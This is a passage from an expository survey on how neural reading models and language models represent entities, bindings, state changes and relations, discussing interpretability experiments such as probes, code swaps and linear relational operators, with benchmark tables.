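The measurements provide much less support for the predicates. The cosine of 0.22 is an average over every marker in the passage, including those that aren't the answer. It shows some overlap between questions and mentions, but not that a question about Rome matches Ben's vector better than Ann's. The average of −0.03 is close to the predicted zero, but positive and negative values can cancel out. Taken at face value, the variance of 0.04 means a standard deviation of 0.2, more than twice the roughly 0.09 expected for two random directions in a space of 128 numbers. The Stanford Reader also compares hidden vectors with W h_q, not with h_q itself. Since W can change a vector's direction, the pointers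 may still affect the attention weights even if the question vector is at right angles to them.

If the 550 or so pointers extended in all 128 directions, they would also leave no direction at right angles to them for the predicates. Onishi describes an arrangement that would avoid this, in which each pointer has two numbers set to 1 or −1 and zeros everywhere else. With d numbers there are 2d(d − 1) such pointers, so 18 numbers are enough for 612 of them. Some of these pointers overlap considerably, but Onishi reports, without giving scores, that they worked reasonably well as fixed, untrained vectors. This shows that a reader can work with compact pointers, but not that the Stanford Reader learned them.

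### Entities inside the predicate

To answer the Clarkson question, the reader has to find the producer who will not press charges against ent212, which means comparing ent212 in the question with ent212 in the passage. But the pointer to ent212 belongs to E, which should have no effect on the match. The reader must therefore also represent ent212 as part of a predicate about somebody else, as Rome is in "lives in Rome". The measurements cover only the pointer to the entity mentioned at each position, so they don't show how the reader represents the other entities in a statement.

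The account therefore describes less than a relation between two entities. In lives_in(Ben, Rome), Ben and Rome are separate items and a program can look up either one, whereas in the vector at "Ben", Rome is part of the predicate. The scoring rule also scores one position at a time. For question B, about the city where the cat's owner lives, it needs a position that already combines keeping the cat with living in Rome. The rule can pick the answer from such a position, but it does not explain how the recurrent network would have combined the two facts.

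### Who-did-What and the one-hot pointers

Wang and colleagues also tested readers on Who-did-What, where the names stay in the text. To make each question, Onishi and others took the first sentence of a news article and removed a person from it, along with any description such as "Apple founder". They searched for a different article, published within two weeks, that mentioned the same person. The reader gets this second article as its passage and chooses among two to five people named in it. One question asks whom Tottenham's manager might allow to leave "if the Bulgaria striker makes it clear he is unhappy". The choices are Robbie Keane and Dimitar Berbatov, and the passage reports that talk of a move had affected Berbatov's performances.

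Simple methods could answer many of the original questions. Choosing the person named most often was right 61% of the time, and choosing the first person named was right 60% of the time. Onishi and others removed questions that these and two other simple methods could answer, until each method scored 32% or 33%, about the same as guessing. They tried to remove as few questions as possible, but still removed 49.9%. The remaining set has 127,786 questions for training, 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. The readers below used a larger training set of 185,978 questions, which was filtered less.

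| Reader | Names in the passage | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford Reader | Unchanged | 45.8 |
| Attention Sum Reader | Unchanged | 58.8 |
| One-Hot Pointer Reader | Unchanged, with pointers added | 64.4 |
| Stanford Reader | Replaced by markers | 64.5 |
| People | Unchanged | 84 |

The human score comes from two annotators and a sample of 100 questions. Onishi attributes most of their errors to mistakes by the programs that built the questions.

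With the names unchanged, the Stanford Reader needs a learned vector for every name that could be an answer. Some of the people in the test questions were never an answer choice in training, so the reader had little chance to learn useful vectors for them. Replacing the names with markers removes this difficulty, and accuracy rises by almost 19 points.

The One-Hot Pointer Reader is a version of the Stanford Reader that keeps the names and adds five numbers to each word's input vector, one for each possible choice. If Ann is the first choice and Ben the second, every mention of Ann gets (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and every mention of Ben gets (0, 1, 0, 0, 0). All other words get zeros. The reader also sets aside five numbers in o, and the largest determines the answer. Part of the hidden vector is therefore a pointer by design, and the reader does as well as the one with markers.

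Wang and colleagues count this as support for their account, because a reader with the proposed structure built in works well. It is only partial support because, although the design fixes which five numbers determine the answer, the recurrent network can still put other information into them, and the attention weights still depend on the whole vector.

Some other scores fit the account less well. The Attention Sum Reader fell from about 70% on CNN to 59% on Who-did-What, while the Stanford Reader with markers fell only from 73% to 65%. Onishi suggests that the Attention Sum Reader had benefited from answers that occur often in the passage, and that the filtering reduced this benefit. But if both readers choose by total attention, frequent answers should have helped both. The comparison is also uneven because only the Stanford Reader had markers.

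### How far the evidence reaches

The evidence for the pointers is stronger than an ordinary probe would provide. The vectors e(a) belong to the reader itself, so there is no separate classifier that could have memorized the answers. The reader also uses the measured products directly, because a candidate's score is their weighted sum. But finding marker a in the vector at position t is not very surprising when a is the word at that position. A pointer to Ben at "He" would be more impressive, but the measurements cover only the positions of the markers themselves.

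Nobody translated the predicate part into words. A probe could have tested whether the vector at "Ben" distinguishes passages where he lives in Rome from passages where he lives in Paris. Without such a test, "predicate" is a name for whatever the vector contains besides the pointer, which might be little more than a record of the neighbouring words. Felix Hill and colleagues built a reader that used only the five words around each candidate, and it answered 66.8% of the CNN test questions correctly. Chen and colleagues took its success as a sign that very local matching can do much of the task.

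The measurements are also observational. An interchange intervention could test both parts. Swapping the pointers of the vectors at "Ann" and "Ben" should change the answer but not the attention weights. In the example, Ann would then score 0.665 and Ben 0.335. Swapping the predicates instead should give the same scores, but by moving the largest attention weight to the word "Ann". If the attention weights changed when the pointers were swapped, pointers would be affecting the match with the question, contrary to the account. Wang and colleagues did not try this, and they would first have had to locate S and E in the trained network.

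Perhaps the most serious objection is that the markers may have forced the separation. Shuffling removes all meaning from a marker, so a successful reader can do little with a marker except use it as a pointer. But "Ben" suggests a man and "Rome" suggests Italy, so a network that reads ordinary names may mix an entity's identity with information about it. All the measured products come from CNN articles with markers. Neither the paper nor the thesis gives the same measurements for the Stanford Reader on unchanged names, where it scored 45.8%.

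Wang and colleagues partly accept this. They think markers help by reducing the number of output vectors the reader has to learn and by suppressing the meanings of the names, which may make it easier for pointers and predicates to separate. They also describe markers as additional linguistic information, since markers show where the candidates are and which mentions belong together. Their One-Hot Pointer Reader provided that information without removing the names, and its score shows that a reader can do just as well with the names still in the text. But it has only five possible outputs, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from marking the mentions and how much from simplifying the output. It also can't show that pointers would emerge from ordinary text, because the researchers supplied them.

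Onishi similarly concludes that readers like the Stanford Reader did not resolve references by themselves when the names were unchanged. Onishi's later transformer also received the positions of each candidate from outside the network. Hoang, Wiseman and Rush (2018), in *Entity Tracking Improves Cloze-style Reading Comprehension*, still traced many of the remaining hard questions to a failure to follow references through a document. They improved results by adding entity features and training the reader to track entities. Language models now need much less of this help. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that models with as few as 410 million parameters follow entities through stories with human-level accuracy.

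## How language models tie facts to entities and follow changes

In the CNN data, markers showed the Stanford Reader which mentions belonged together. A language model gets ordinary text without these markers and has to keep Ben's city apart from Ann's. Researchers use the term "binding" for keeping track of which attribute belongs to which entity. A model that stored only "Ann", "Ben", "Paris" and "Rome" would have the words it needed for question A but couldn't choose between the two people.

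### Shared codes

Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt proposed in 2024 that a language model gives an entity and its attribute the same code, which they called a binding ID. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, describe the code as a vector that the model adds to its information about the word itself. For the example passage, this would give:

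```
vector at "Ann"   = name(Ann)   + b1
vector at "Paris" = city(Paris) + b1
vector at "Ben"   = name(Ben)   + b2
vector at "Rome"  = city(Rome)  + b2
```

The codes b1 and b2 contain nothing about Ann or Rome. To answer "Who lives in Rome?", the model looks up the code at "Rome", which is b2, and returns the name with the same code. An intervention can test this account. If a researcher swaps b1 and b2 only at the two names, the answer should change from Ben to Ann. If the researcher also swaps them at the cities, the answer should change back to Ben, because Ben and Rome have matching codes again.

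Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, ran a swap of this kind on small transformers trained from scratch. Each input lists two entity-attribute pairs and then repeats one of the entities, as in "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", and the model has to supply "tall". Li and Webb averaged the vectors at the last word separately for inputs that asked about the first pair and inputs that asked about the second. On new inputs, they subtracted one average from the vector at the last word and added the other. With varied training data, the model then gave the other entity's attribute every time. They computed the averages from half of the entities and tested on the other half, so the codes did not depend on particular names.

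A second test separates the code from the answer. The correct answer is "Paris" for both "Ann Paris Ben Rome Ann" and "Ben Rome Ann Paris Ann", but Ann is in the first pair of one input and the second pair of the other. If an attention head carries the code for "first pair", copying its output from the first input into the second should push the model towards "Rome". Li and Webb found this effect mainly in two heads of the first layer.

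Shared codes would also allow a researcher to read facts from a model without waiting for its answer. Feng and Steinhardt, working with Stuart Russell, developed propositional probes, which are meant to output statements such as lives_in(Ben, Rome) from a model's internal activity. Getting that statement from the example passage requires knowing that a vector at one position represents Ben, a vector at another represents Rome, and the two share a code. Without the code, the vectors would yield two people and two cities but not who lives where. Such a readout would be most useful when it differed from the model's answer. If the vectors paired Ben with Rome and the model still answered "Ann", the mistake probably happened after the model read the sentence.

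### Position, word and pointer

A readout based on codes is only as good as those codes, which earlier studies mostly described as positional. In this account, the model works out that Rome is in the second group of entities and returns the person from that group. This description fitted well when the text contained two or three groups. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested up to 20 groups and found that models combine position with two other signals.

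One mechanism, the lexical mechanism, uses the name in the question. Attention in these language models only goes backwards, so the vector at "Rome" can include information about Ben, whose name came earlier in the sentence. To answer "Where does Ben live?", the model can therefore search for a position whose vector contains "Ben", and it finds "Rome".

The same search fails for "Who lives in Rome?" The model processes "Ben" before "Rome", so the vector at "Ben" cannot contain the city. The model can still answer using what Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the reflexive mechanism. It copies a pointer to Ben forward to "Rome" in the passage, then to "Rome" in the question, and uses the pointer at the last position to retrieve "Ben".

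In all three mechanisms, information at the end of the text directs attention to an earlier position. Nikhil Prakash and colleagues called this pattern a lookback. The later position has a pointer that matches an address at the earlier one, and the match lets the model fetch the information stored there.

In a normal passage the three signals lead to the same answer, so the answer shows nothing about which of them the model used. Gur-Arieh and colleagues constructed pairs of inputs in which the signals disagree:

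| | Base | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Answer | tea | pie |

They copied the vector at the last position from the source run into the base run, at the last layer before the model retrieves its answer. The model should then answer "jam" if the vector means "second group", "ale" if it means "whatever goes with Ann", and "pie" if it is a pointer to "pie". If the copy has no effect, the answer stays "tea".

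The answer "pie" is ambiguous, because the model would also give it if the vector already contained the finished answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore replaced "pie" in the source with "cod", which the base does not mention. Copying the vector at the usual layer no longer produced the source's answer, as expected if the vector held a pointer to a word that the base lacks. Copying it one layer later did produce "cod". The model could therefore give an answer that was missing from the passage, so the earlier vector must have contained only the pointer.

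The experiments covered nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, from Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. All nine ran on two tasks, one about objects in boxes and one about musicians, and two ran on all ten tasks. In most tasks, each group has three entities, such as a person, a style of music and an instrument.

The pattern was similar throughout. With 20 groups, position determined the answer almost alone when it indicated the first or last group. When it indicated a middle group, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers from Gemma-2-2B, the smallest model. The reflexive signal made up for most of this weakness when the answer was the first entity in its group, and the lexical signal did when the answer was the last. Both contributed when the answer was in between. This fits the fact that attention only reaches back to earlier text. Many of the remaining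 answers came from groups near the one that position indicated, so the model still seemed to have the approximate location.

The 20% describes what happens when researchers make the signals indicate different entities, not how often the model is right. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made position agree with whichever other signal was dominant, the model consistently chose the entity that both indicated.

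### Predicting the mixture

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also wrote the mixture as a formula. If i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals indicate, the score of the answer in group i is:

```
score(i) = w_pos × N(i; i_P, σ²)
         + w_lex   if i = i_L
         + w_ref   if i = i_R
```

N is a bell curve centred on i_P, so neighbouring groups also receive some of the positional score. Its width σ depends on i_P and is greatest around the middle of the list. The other two signals each add to the score of a single group, with weights that depend on the group's position. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

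With 20 groups, there are 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 combinations of i_P, i_L and i_R. The researchers made 150 interventions for each, averaged the model's probabilities, and fitted the formula to 70% of the combinations. They kept half of the rest for testing. Their measure of similarity is 1 when the predicted and actual probabilities are identical. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B on the music task.

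| Prediction | Answer first in its group | Answer second | Answer third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three signals | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the lexical signal | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive signal | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without the positional signal | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

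The full formula averages 0.95. A formula that uses only the exact position averages 0.44, which is worse than treating all the groups as equally likely, because it puts all the probability on one group, often the wrong one.

The formula is much closer to a tested causal account than Wang and colleagues' measurements of pointers and predicates, because it predicts the results of interventions that were not used to fit it. But 0.95 is a similarity between probabilities, so it does not mean that the formula predicts 95% of the answers. The test combinations came from the same task as the training ones, although separate fits for a sports task and for a Qwen model showed similar trends. The formula predicts how the model weighs the three signals but does not explain how the model built them from the sentences.

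### Longer and more varied text

Lists of who loves what are unlike most text, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote 1,000 filler sentences with nothing to track, such as "this is a known fact", and put up to 500 tokens of them between groups. In Gemma-2-2B, the mixture changed little at first, even when the text became ten times as long. With more filler, the lexical signal weakened and the model relied a little more on position, though the positional signal became less precise. At 10,000 tokens, the model had almost no positional information about the first half of the groups, except for the very first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest this could help explain why language models often overlook facts in the middle of a long text.

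They also varied the wording by choosing at random among 12 phrasings for each group, so an object might be "stored in" one box and "left in" another. The results stayed the same.

These tests make it less likely that the mechanisms depend on one sentence pattern. The filler is still easier to handle than a real article, which would mention other people and cities between Ben and the question. A distractor such as "Jeff Dean lives in Milan" adds another group that the model can attend to, while "this is a known fact" only adds distance.

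### Keeping a running state

Suppose the passage continues, "Ann and Ben swap homes." A reader could update its facts immediately, as SHRDLU did with its blocks, so that it holds lives_in(Ann, Rome) before anyone asks a question. Or it could leave the original facts alone and work out the effect of the swap when a question requires it. Only the first method would give someone inspecting the reader an up-to-date list of facts at any point in the text.

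Some early evidence seemed to favour a running state. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) studied the transformers BART and T5 on two kinds of text. Alchemy describes beakers of coloured liquid and gives instructions to pour, mix or drain them. TextWorld consists of transcripts from a text game with rooms, keys and chests. Li and colleagues trained linear probes to label statements such as "the chest is open" as true or false, or, for TextWorld, undetermined.

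| | Alchemy: entities (%) | Alchemy: whole situations (%) | TextWorld: entities (%) | TextWorld: whole situations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| Probe on an untrained network | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Assuming that nothing changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |

An entity counts as correct only if the probe labels every statement about it correctly, and a situation only if every entity in it is correct. The bottom row shows how much of the entity score requires no tracking. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* reports that Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster later found that most of the probe's accuracy came from such trivial cases. The scores for whole situations are stronger evidence of tracking, although even at the better score the probe got almost half of the situations wrong.

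Li and colleagues also tested whether the model used this information. They took two texts about the same beakers, one ending with an instruction to drain the first beaker and the other with an instruction to drain the second. They then replaced the first text's vectors for the second beaker with those from the second text. Neither text describes both beakers as empty, but after the replacement, 75.4% of the instructions T5 generated next were consistent with both being empty, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% after the unaltered texts. For BART, the figure rose from about 20% or less to 57.7%.

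The replaced vectors came from the description at the beginning of the text, before the draining. They could still reflect the draining because T5 and BART process the whole input in both directions before they generate any output. Most current language models process text from left to right, so the vector at "Ben lives in Rome" cannot reflect a later move. If such a model keeps a running state, it has to store the updated facts at a later position in the text.

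### Looking for the updated facts

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for those facts in left-to-right models. Their texts describe the contents of seven boxes, then list operations such as "Put the watch into Box 1" or "Remove the jar from Box 2". The text ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the model continues it.

For each of 100 objects, they trained a global probe to tell from the vector at the final "the" which box, if any, the object was in. They trained local probes on the same vector to tell only whether the object was in the box the question was about. If the model kept a full list of box contents there, both kinds of probe should work. In CodeLlama-13B, the local probes reached nearly 90% accuracy on objects that the text mentioned, where guessing would give about 50%. The global probes stayed below 30%, where guessing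 would give about 12%. Other probes could easily tell whether the text had mentioned an object. The vector therefore contained information about which objects had been mentioned and which were in the box the question was about, but very little about which were in the other six.

Tang and colleagues concluded that the model collects the information it needs in parallel when the question arrives, rather than applying one change after another in successive layers once it has identified the relevant box. They also trained probes for the box's earlier contents. If the layers worked in sequence, these contents should have been clearest in earlier layers, but the probes showed no such order. Probes also could not recover the updated contents of a box from the phrase that had just changed them.

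Failed probes are weaker evidence than successful ones. These probes were all linear, so they would have missed a list of contents stored in a more complicated form. But the conclusion is more convincing because Tang and colleagues then found how the model handles particular operations and used this to predict mistakes.

### A removal that applies everywhere

Language models process an object being put into a box much as they process the original description of where objects are. Tang and colleagues traced both through the attention heads and found that different heads connect the object to its box in each case, but the positional information then travels along largely the same directions. Directions they had identified for one case also worked for the other.

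Removing an object is different because its name should not appear in the answer. Tang and colleagues found that a "Remove" phrase lowers the removed object's rank among the possible answers, even when the question is about a different box. They then trained probes to distinguish between objects that were present in a box, absent or removed. The probes worked at the object's name in the phrase and at the box number.

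Interventions showed that the model uses only one of these. When the researchers erased the probe's information at "jar" in "Remove the jar from Box 2", the jar reappeared in the model's answers. Erasing it at "2" had no such effect. So the vector at the box number records where the jar was removed from, but the model seems to act on a tag at "jar" that marks it only as removed. A propositional probe should reveal this kind of mismatch, where the vectors contain the correct fact but the model answers from cruder information.

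In the usual test texts the shortcut does no harm, since each object occurs only once. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 texts for each of three situations in which it should fail:

| Situation | Example | Object wrongly left out: CodeLlama-13B (%) | Llama-3.1-70B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from the wrong box | The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84 | 49 |
| Same kind of object in two boxes | There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56 | 27 |
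| Removed, then put elsewhere | Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62 | 1 |

Erasing the tag corrected between 59% and 74% of the mistakes in the first two situations. It corrected a smaller share in the third (24% for CodeLlama and 50% for Llama), where the model also has to determine which operation came last.

The two-pill case is the fairest of these tests, because a person might also hesitate over an instruction to take a hat out of a box that does not contain it. The larger model made fewer mistakes in every situation and almost none with the peach, so some of this brittleness may disappear with scale. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so nobody can infer the error rates of current systems from them. But the researchers used a description of the steps to predict wrong answers before they had seen any, as one could with QUARC's trace for "Who does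 not live in Rome?"

### Swapping the codes

Oh and Demberg studied a single swap: Box R contains the rabbit, Box S the sock and Box T the toy, and the text then says to swap the items of Box S and Box R. Asked about Box R, the model should answer "sock". With a running state, it would now hold contains(R, sock). Oh and Demberg propose that the model instead keeps the original codes, 0 for Box R and the rabbit and 1 for Box S and the sock, and exchanges them only during retrieval:

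```
question about Box R  →  code 0
swap of R and S       →  0 becomes 1, 1 becomes 0
look up code 1        →  sock
```

The interventions covered two Gemma and two Llama models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. In Gemma-2-9B, information about the sock went directly from its first mention in the text to the answer, while information about the boxes passed through the swap sentence and the question. If the model had rewritten its facts after the swap, one would expect information about the sock to pass through a new representation of Box R. In another test, copying the vector at the full stop after the swap mainly affected the answer about one box. Copying the vector at the final colon, where the model is about to answer, had a stronger effect on the answers about all three boxes.

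Oh and Demberg then searched for the attention heads responsible. In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of 672 heads were enough to choose the right object 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the whole model. Random sets of 38 heads were right 34% of the time, about the same as guessing among three objects. In the other three models, 40 to 83 heads were enough for between 71% and 91% accuracy, and in Llama-3.2-3B the selected heads were exactly as accurate as the full model.

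One group of these heads appears to do the lookup. An attention head compares a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each earlier position and gives the most attention to the best matches. If the match depends on codes, changing the code in the query should send attention to the wrong object, and changing the keys in the same way should send it back to the right one. Swapping b1 and b2 at Ann and Ben, and then at their cities, follows the same logic.

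In Gemma-2-9B, changing the query moved the heads' strongest attention to the other code in 47% of cases, compared with 12% when the query and keys were changed together and 6% for a random change. In Gemma-3-12B, changing the query moved the strongest attention in 4% of cases, fewer than the 8% for a random change. In the two Llama models, changing the keys had a clear effect, but changing the query as well did not cancel it. Oh and Demberg regard these as different versions of one strategy. That may be right, but of the four models, only Gemma-2-9B clearly shows the full pattern of matching codes.

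They agree with Tang and colleagues on the main point, that the model does most of the computation when it reaches the question. Together the two studies cover putting, removing, moving and swapping, but only with boxes and in short texts.

### Stories instead of boxes

The task with seven numbered boxes is unlike ordinary reading and may be harder, so *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* used short stories about tidying a room. In one, Sophia puts a key into a basket, notices a photo there, moves the key to a box and then moves the photo to a bag. The question is where the key is. The stories had five levels of difficulty, from one object that stays in one place to four objects in four places.

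The study also tested 48 people on the first four levels. They had 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer. When they wrote the answer themselves, they got 87% right on the easiest level and 65% on the hardest. When they chose between two answers, they got 89% and 76%. Their accuracy depended on the number of things to track, but not on how recently the story had mentioned the object.

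Among the small Pythia models, accuracy rose from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion. The researchers tested these models by comparing the probabilities of two continuations rather than asking a question. One continuation had the character pick up the object from the wrong place, so guessing would give 50%. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, with about 70 billion parameters each, were nearly perfect at every level, including when they had to write the answer. Replacing "postcard" with an invented word such as "pothlard", or with something absurd like a cathedral, changed accuracy by no more than three percentage points, so the models were evidently not guessing from which objects usually belong in drawers.

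These results show that following objects through a story does not require a very large model, but they don't show that the models keep track of the whole scene. The questions are about where an object ended up, and a reader can answer them by finding the last sentence that moves the object and giving the destination. This rule correctly answers all eleven of the paper's printed examples with open questions. It does not require tracking the scene as it changes, and it would not be enough to answer Tang and colleagues' question about everything in a box. The paper notes that its tests cannot identify the method the models use.

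### Right answers with and without codes

Li and Webb trained their own models and controlled all the data the models received, so they could investigate whether a model can answer correctly without codes for entities.

Li and Webb's main task is about rules rather than people. An input such as "pen sun sun cat tree" starts with an example of the pattern ABB, so the next word should be "tree". After "pen sun pen cat tree", which starts with ABA, it should be "cat". The actual inputs used arbitrary tokens. To look for a code, they computed the average vector at the third word for each pattern. They then subtracted one average and added the other on new inputs, as in the swap described earlier. The flip rate is the share of inputs for which the model then gives the other pattern's answer.

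One series of experiments varied how many words had a fixed role. At one extreme, any word could be an A or a B. At the other, half of the words occurred only as A and the other half only as B. In that case, a model can learn to identify the pattern from the third word alone, without comparing it with the first two, because an A word in that position always means ABA.

When no words had fixed roles, the flip rate was 98%. When every word had a fixed role, it fell almost to zero, though accuracy on familiar kinds of input stayed close to its maximum. The difference showed in the models' answers only when Li and Webb reversed the roles at test time. Models trained on a vocabulary of 100 words with fixed roles then failed, but models trained on a much larger vocabulary still answered correctly, presumably because so many separate associations are harder to learn than the pattern.

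Other kinds of variety had similar effects. The flip rate was 0% with 50 words, 5% with 100 and close to 100% with 500 or more. With 100 words, training on ten patterns instead of two raised the rate from 5% to 95%. The network's design mattered much less. A plain network without attention also reached 100% when the data was varied enough.

Fixed roles lowered the flip rate less on the task with "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob". When some words were always entities and the rest always attributes, the rate fell from 100% to 44%. This may be because knowing that "tall" is an attribute does not reveal whether it belongs to Alice or to Bob, so the model still has to connect the attribute to the right person somehow.

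Ordinary language resembles both kinds of training data. "Rome" is nearly always a city and "Ben" nearly always a person, but there are also a great many names and things to say about them. It is unclear from Li and Webb's small models which of these properties matters more for a large model.

Correct answers to familiar questions are poor evidence of entity structure. Two models can score the same when only one of them has a code that researchers can swap. A single model can also gain such a code without any change in its score. In the models with 50 or 100 words, the flip rate rose sharply only long after accuracy had levelled off. A low flip rate doesn't rule out entity structure, because the intervention shifts an average vector and could miss a code stored in another form.

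If a language model answers question A correctly, testing it on a second passage about Ann and Ben would add little. Testing it on a passage about a woman called Paris who lives in a village called Ben would be more informative, and swapping the codes inside the model would be more informative still.

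## How language models encode relations, and what relation triples leave out

A shared code can link Ben and Rome in a model, but it doesn't specify how they are related. Ben might live in Rome, come from it or hate it. A triple has a slot for the relation, so explaining the network in terms of entities and relations requires finding something in it that encodes "lives in".

Language models learn some relations in training, such as which instrument Miles Davis played, and get others from the passage they are reading, such as where a fictional character named Ben lives. Machine reading depends on relations from the passage, but much of the detailed research on how networks represent relations concerns those learned in training.

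### A relation as a linear function

By the middle layers of a language model, the vector at a famous name contains many facts about the person. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked how a model gets from this vector to the one fact that a prompt requires. After "Miles Davis plays the", the model does many layers of non-linear arithmetic before it produces "trumpet". For some relations, they proposed, a single linear step gives nearly the same result:

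```
o ≈ W_r s + b_r
```

Here s is the vector at the last token of the subject's name, and o is the last-layer vector from which the model predicts its next word. W_r, a table of numbers, and b_r, a vector, are both specific to the relation r. If r links musicians to their instruments, the same W_r and b_r should map Miles Davis to the trumpet and Carol Jantsch to the tuba. This is called a linear relational embedding, and W_r and b_r together are the relation's operator.

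Hernandez and colleagues derive W_r from the model instead of training it. They measure how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly. If s and o were single numbers, the model might give o = 5 at s = 2, with o rising three times as fast as s. Then W_r is 3 and b_r is 5 − 3 × 2 = −1, so for a new subject with s = 3 the formula predicts 8. For the real vectors, they average these measurements over eight subjects. Each prompt first lists the other seven subjects with their answers, to make the relation clear. They also multiply W_r by a constant, 2.25 for the model GPT-J, because the measured rates of change are too small. Without it, b_r tends to dominate, and the formula gives much the same answer for every subject.

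The operator should also work for subjects that were not used to calculate it. Hernandez and colleagues define its faithfulness as the share of new subjects for which it predicts the same first token as the full model. This is narrower than the faithfulness of an explanation, because it compares only the answers, not the steps that lead to them.

Hernandez and colleagues tried 47 relations, covering general facts, common sense, word forms and social stereotypes, and kept only the examples the model got right. For 48% of the relations, the linear operator agreed with the model on a majority of subjects. For company CEOs, no linear method they tried agreed with the model more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J could name the CEOs of 69 companies. The clearest failures were relations whose answers are people or companies. They suggest that there may be too many possible answers for the model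 to encode linearly in one layer.

An operator could match the model's answers without resembling anything the model does, so they also ran the formula backwards to change an answer. To make Miles Davis play the guitar, they took the output vector o′ for Cat Stevens, who does play it, and calculated the change in s that should produce it:

```
s_new = s + W_r⁻¹ ( o′ − o )
```

They then replaced s with s_new in the model and checked whether its top prediction was now "guitar". Across relations, these edits worked about as well as inserting Cat Stevens's own vector would. Their success also correlated strongly with faithfulness (0.84) when the researchers chose the settings that made the edits most effective. This is good evidence that the model's answer depends on s roughly as the operator describes, but weaker evidence about normal runs. The calculation favours directions that strongly affect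 the output, whether or not real subjects differ much along them, so Makelov and colleagues' worry about unused pathways could apply here too.

### When the operator fails

Half of the relations had no good operator, but the model may still store them in a linear form, because eight examples may be too few to find one. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trained linear probes on far more examples per relation and tested them on subjects they had not seen. The probes had to predict the vector that the model uses to score the answer word, for which Hernandez and colleagues had reported no linear encoding. Each prediction was graded by the reciprocal of the right answer's rank among roughly 100,000 tokens, which is 1 for first place and 0.5 for second. At the best layer, the average was 0.69 for facts about people and 0.44 for facts about films.

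In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) came to a similar conclusion about predicates of whole sentences, rather than relations between two entities. They asked two models what language a sentence was in, what tense it used, whether it stated an opinion, and whether it was true. A linear probe then had to reproduce the model's answer probabilities from the model's vector for the sentence without the question. For tense and truth, the probe's agreement with the model's preferred answer was about 0.9 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The operators of Hernandez and colleagues came close to this only for truth.

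In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe could recover language and tense from early layers, while opinion and truth were clearest in the middle ones. The smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, did much worse on language (0.62 against 0.98), and it answered the opinion question so uniformly that the probe's result on that question means little. Valer and colleagues scored the probe against the model's answers rather than the correct ones. Llama often misjudged which sentences stated opinions, but the probe could still roughly recover its wrong answers from the middle layers.

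### Relations or properties

An operator made for one relation can also work for another, which should not happen if W_r corresponded to the middle slot of a triple. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) showed this in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* by applying the operator for each of 79 relations to the subjects of all the others. Many of the relations overlapped in meaning. Three of them link a characteristic, a university degree or an occupation to a gender, and their operators were interchangeable, scoring about 0.65 in every combination. The occupation operator even did better on characteristics than the characteristic operator did. Operators that produce countries also worked on each other's subjects, but usually not on the subjects of relations with other kinds of answer.

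Christ and colleagues concluded that such an operator extracts a property, such as "the country that goes with this", rather than encoding a particular relation. That would explain why the operators compress so well. The 47 original operators contain about 788 million numbers, and a shared structure with fewer than a million reproduced the answers better than operators estimated from eight examples. But on subjects held out from training, the shared structure scored only 0.42 on the larger set of relations, while always guessing the most common answer scored 0.30. These percentages are not directly comparable with those of Hernandez and colleagues, because Christ and colleagues trained their operators and scored them against the true answer, not the model's.

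The difference between a property and a relation matters for machine reading. A person's country of birth and country of residence are both countries associated with that person, so an operator that extracted only "country" could not distinguish lives_in(Ben, Italy) from born_in(Ben, Italy).

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, may have located part of the missing distinction. They split the formula into W_r s, which depends on the subject, and b_r, which does not. On 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, the operators for "capital" and "largest city" each gave 12 correct answers. Combining b_r from the capital operator with W_r s from the largest-city operator still gave 12 correct capitals. The reverse combination gave only 8 correct largest cities. Since b_r for capitals produced no capital by itself,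 it seems to select among what the subject's vector makes available. This may not hold for all relations. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) reports that for word forms, such as a noun and its plural, W_r works nearly as well without b_r.

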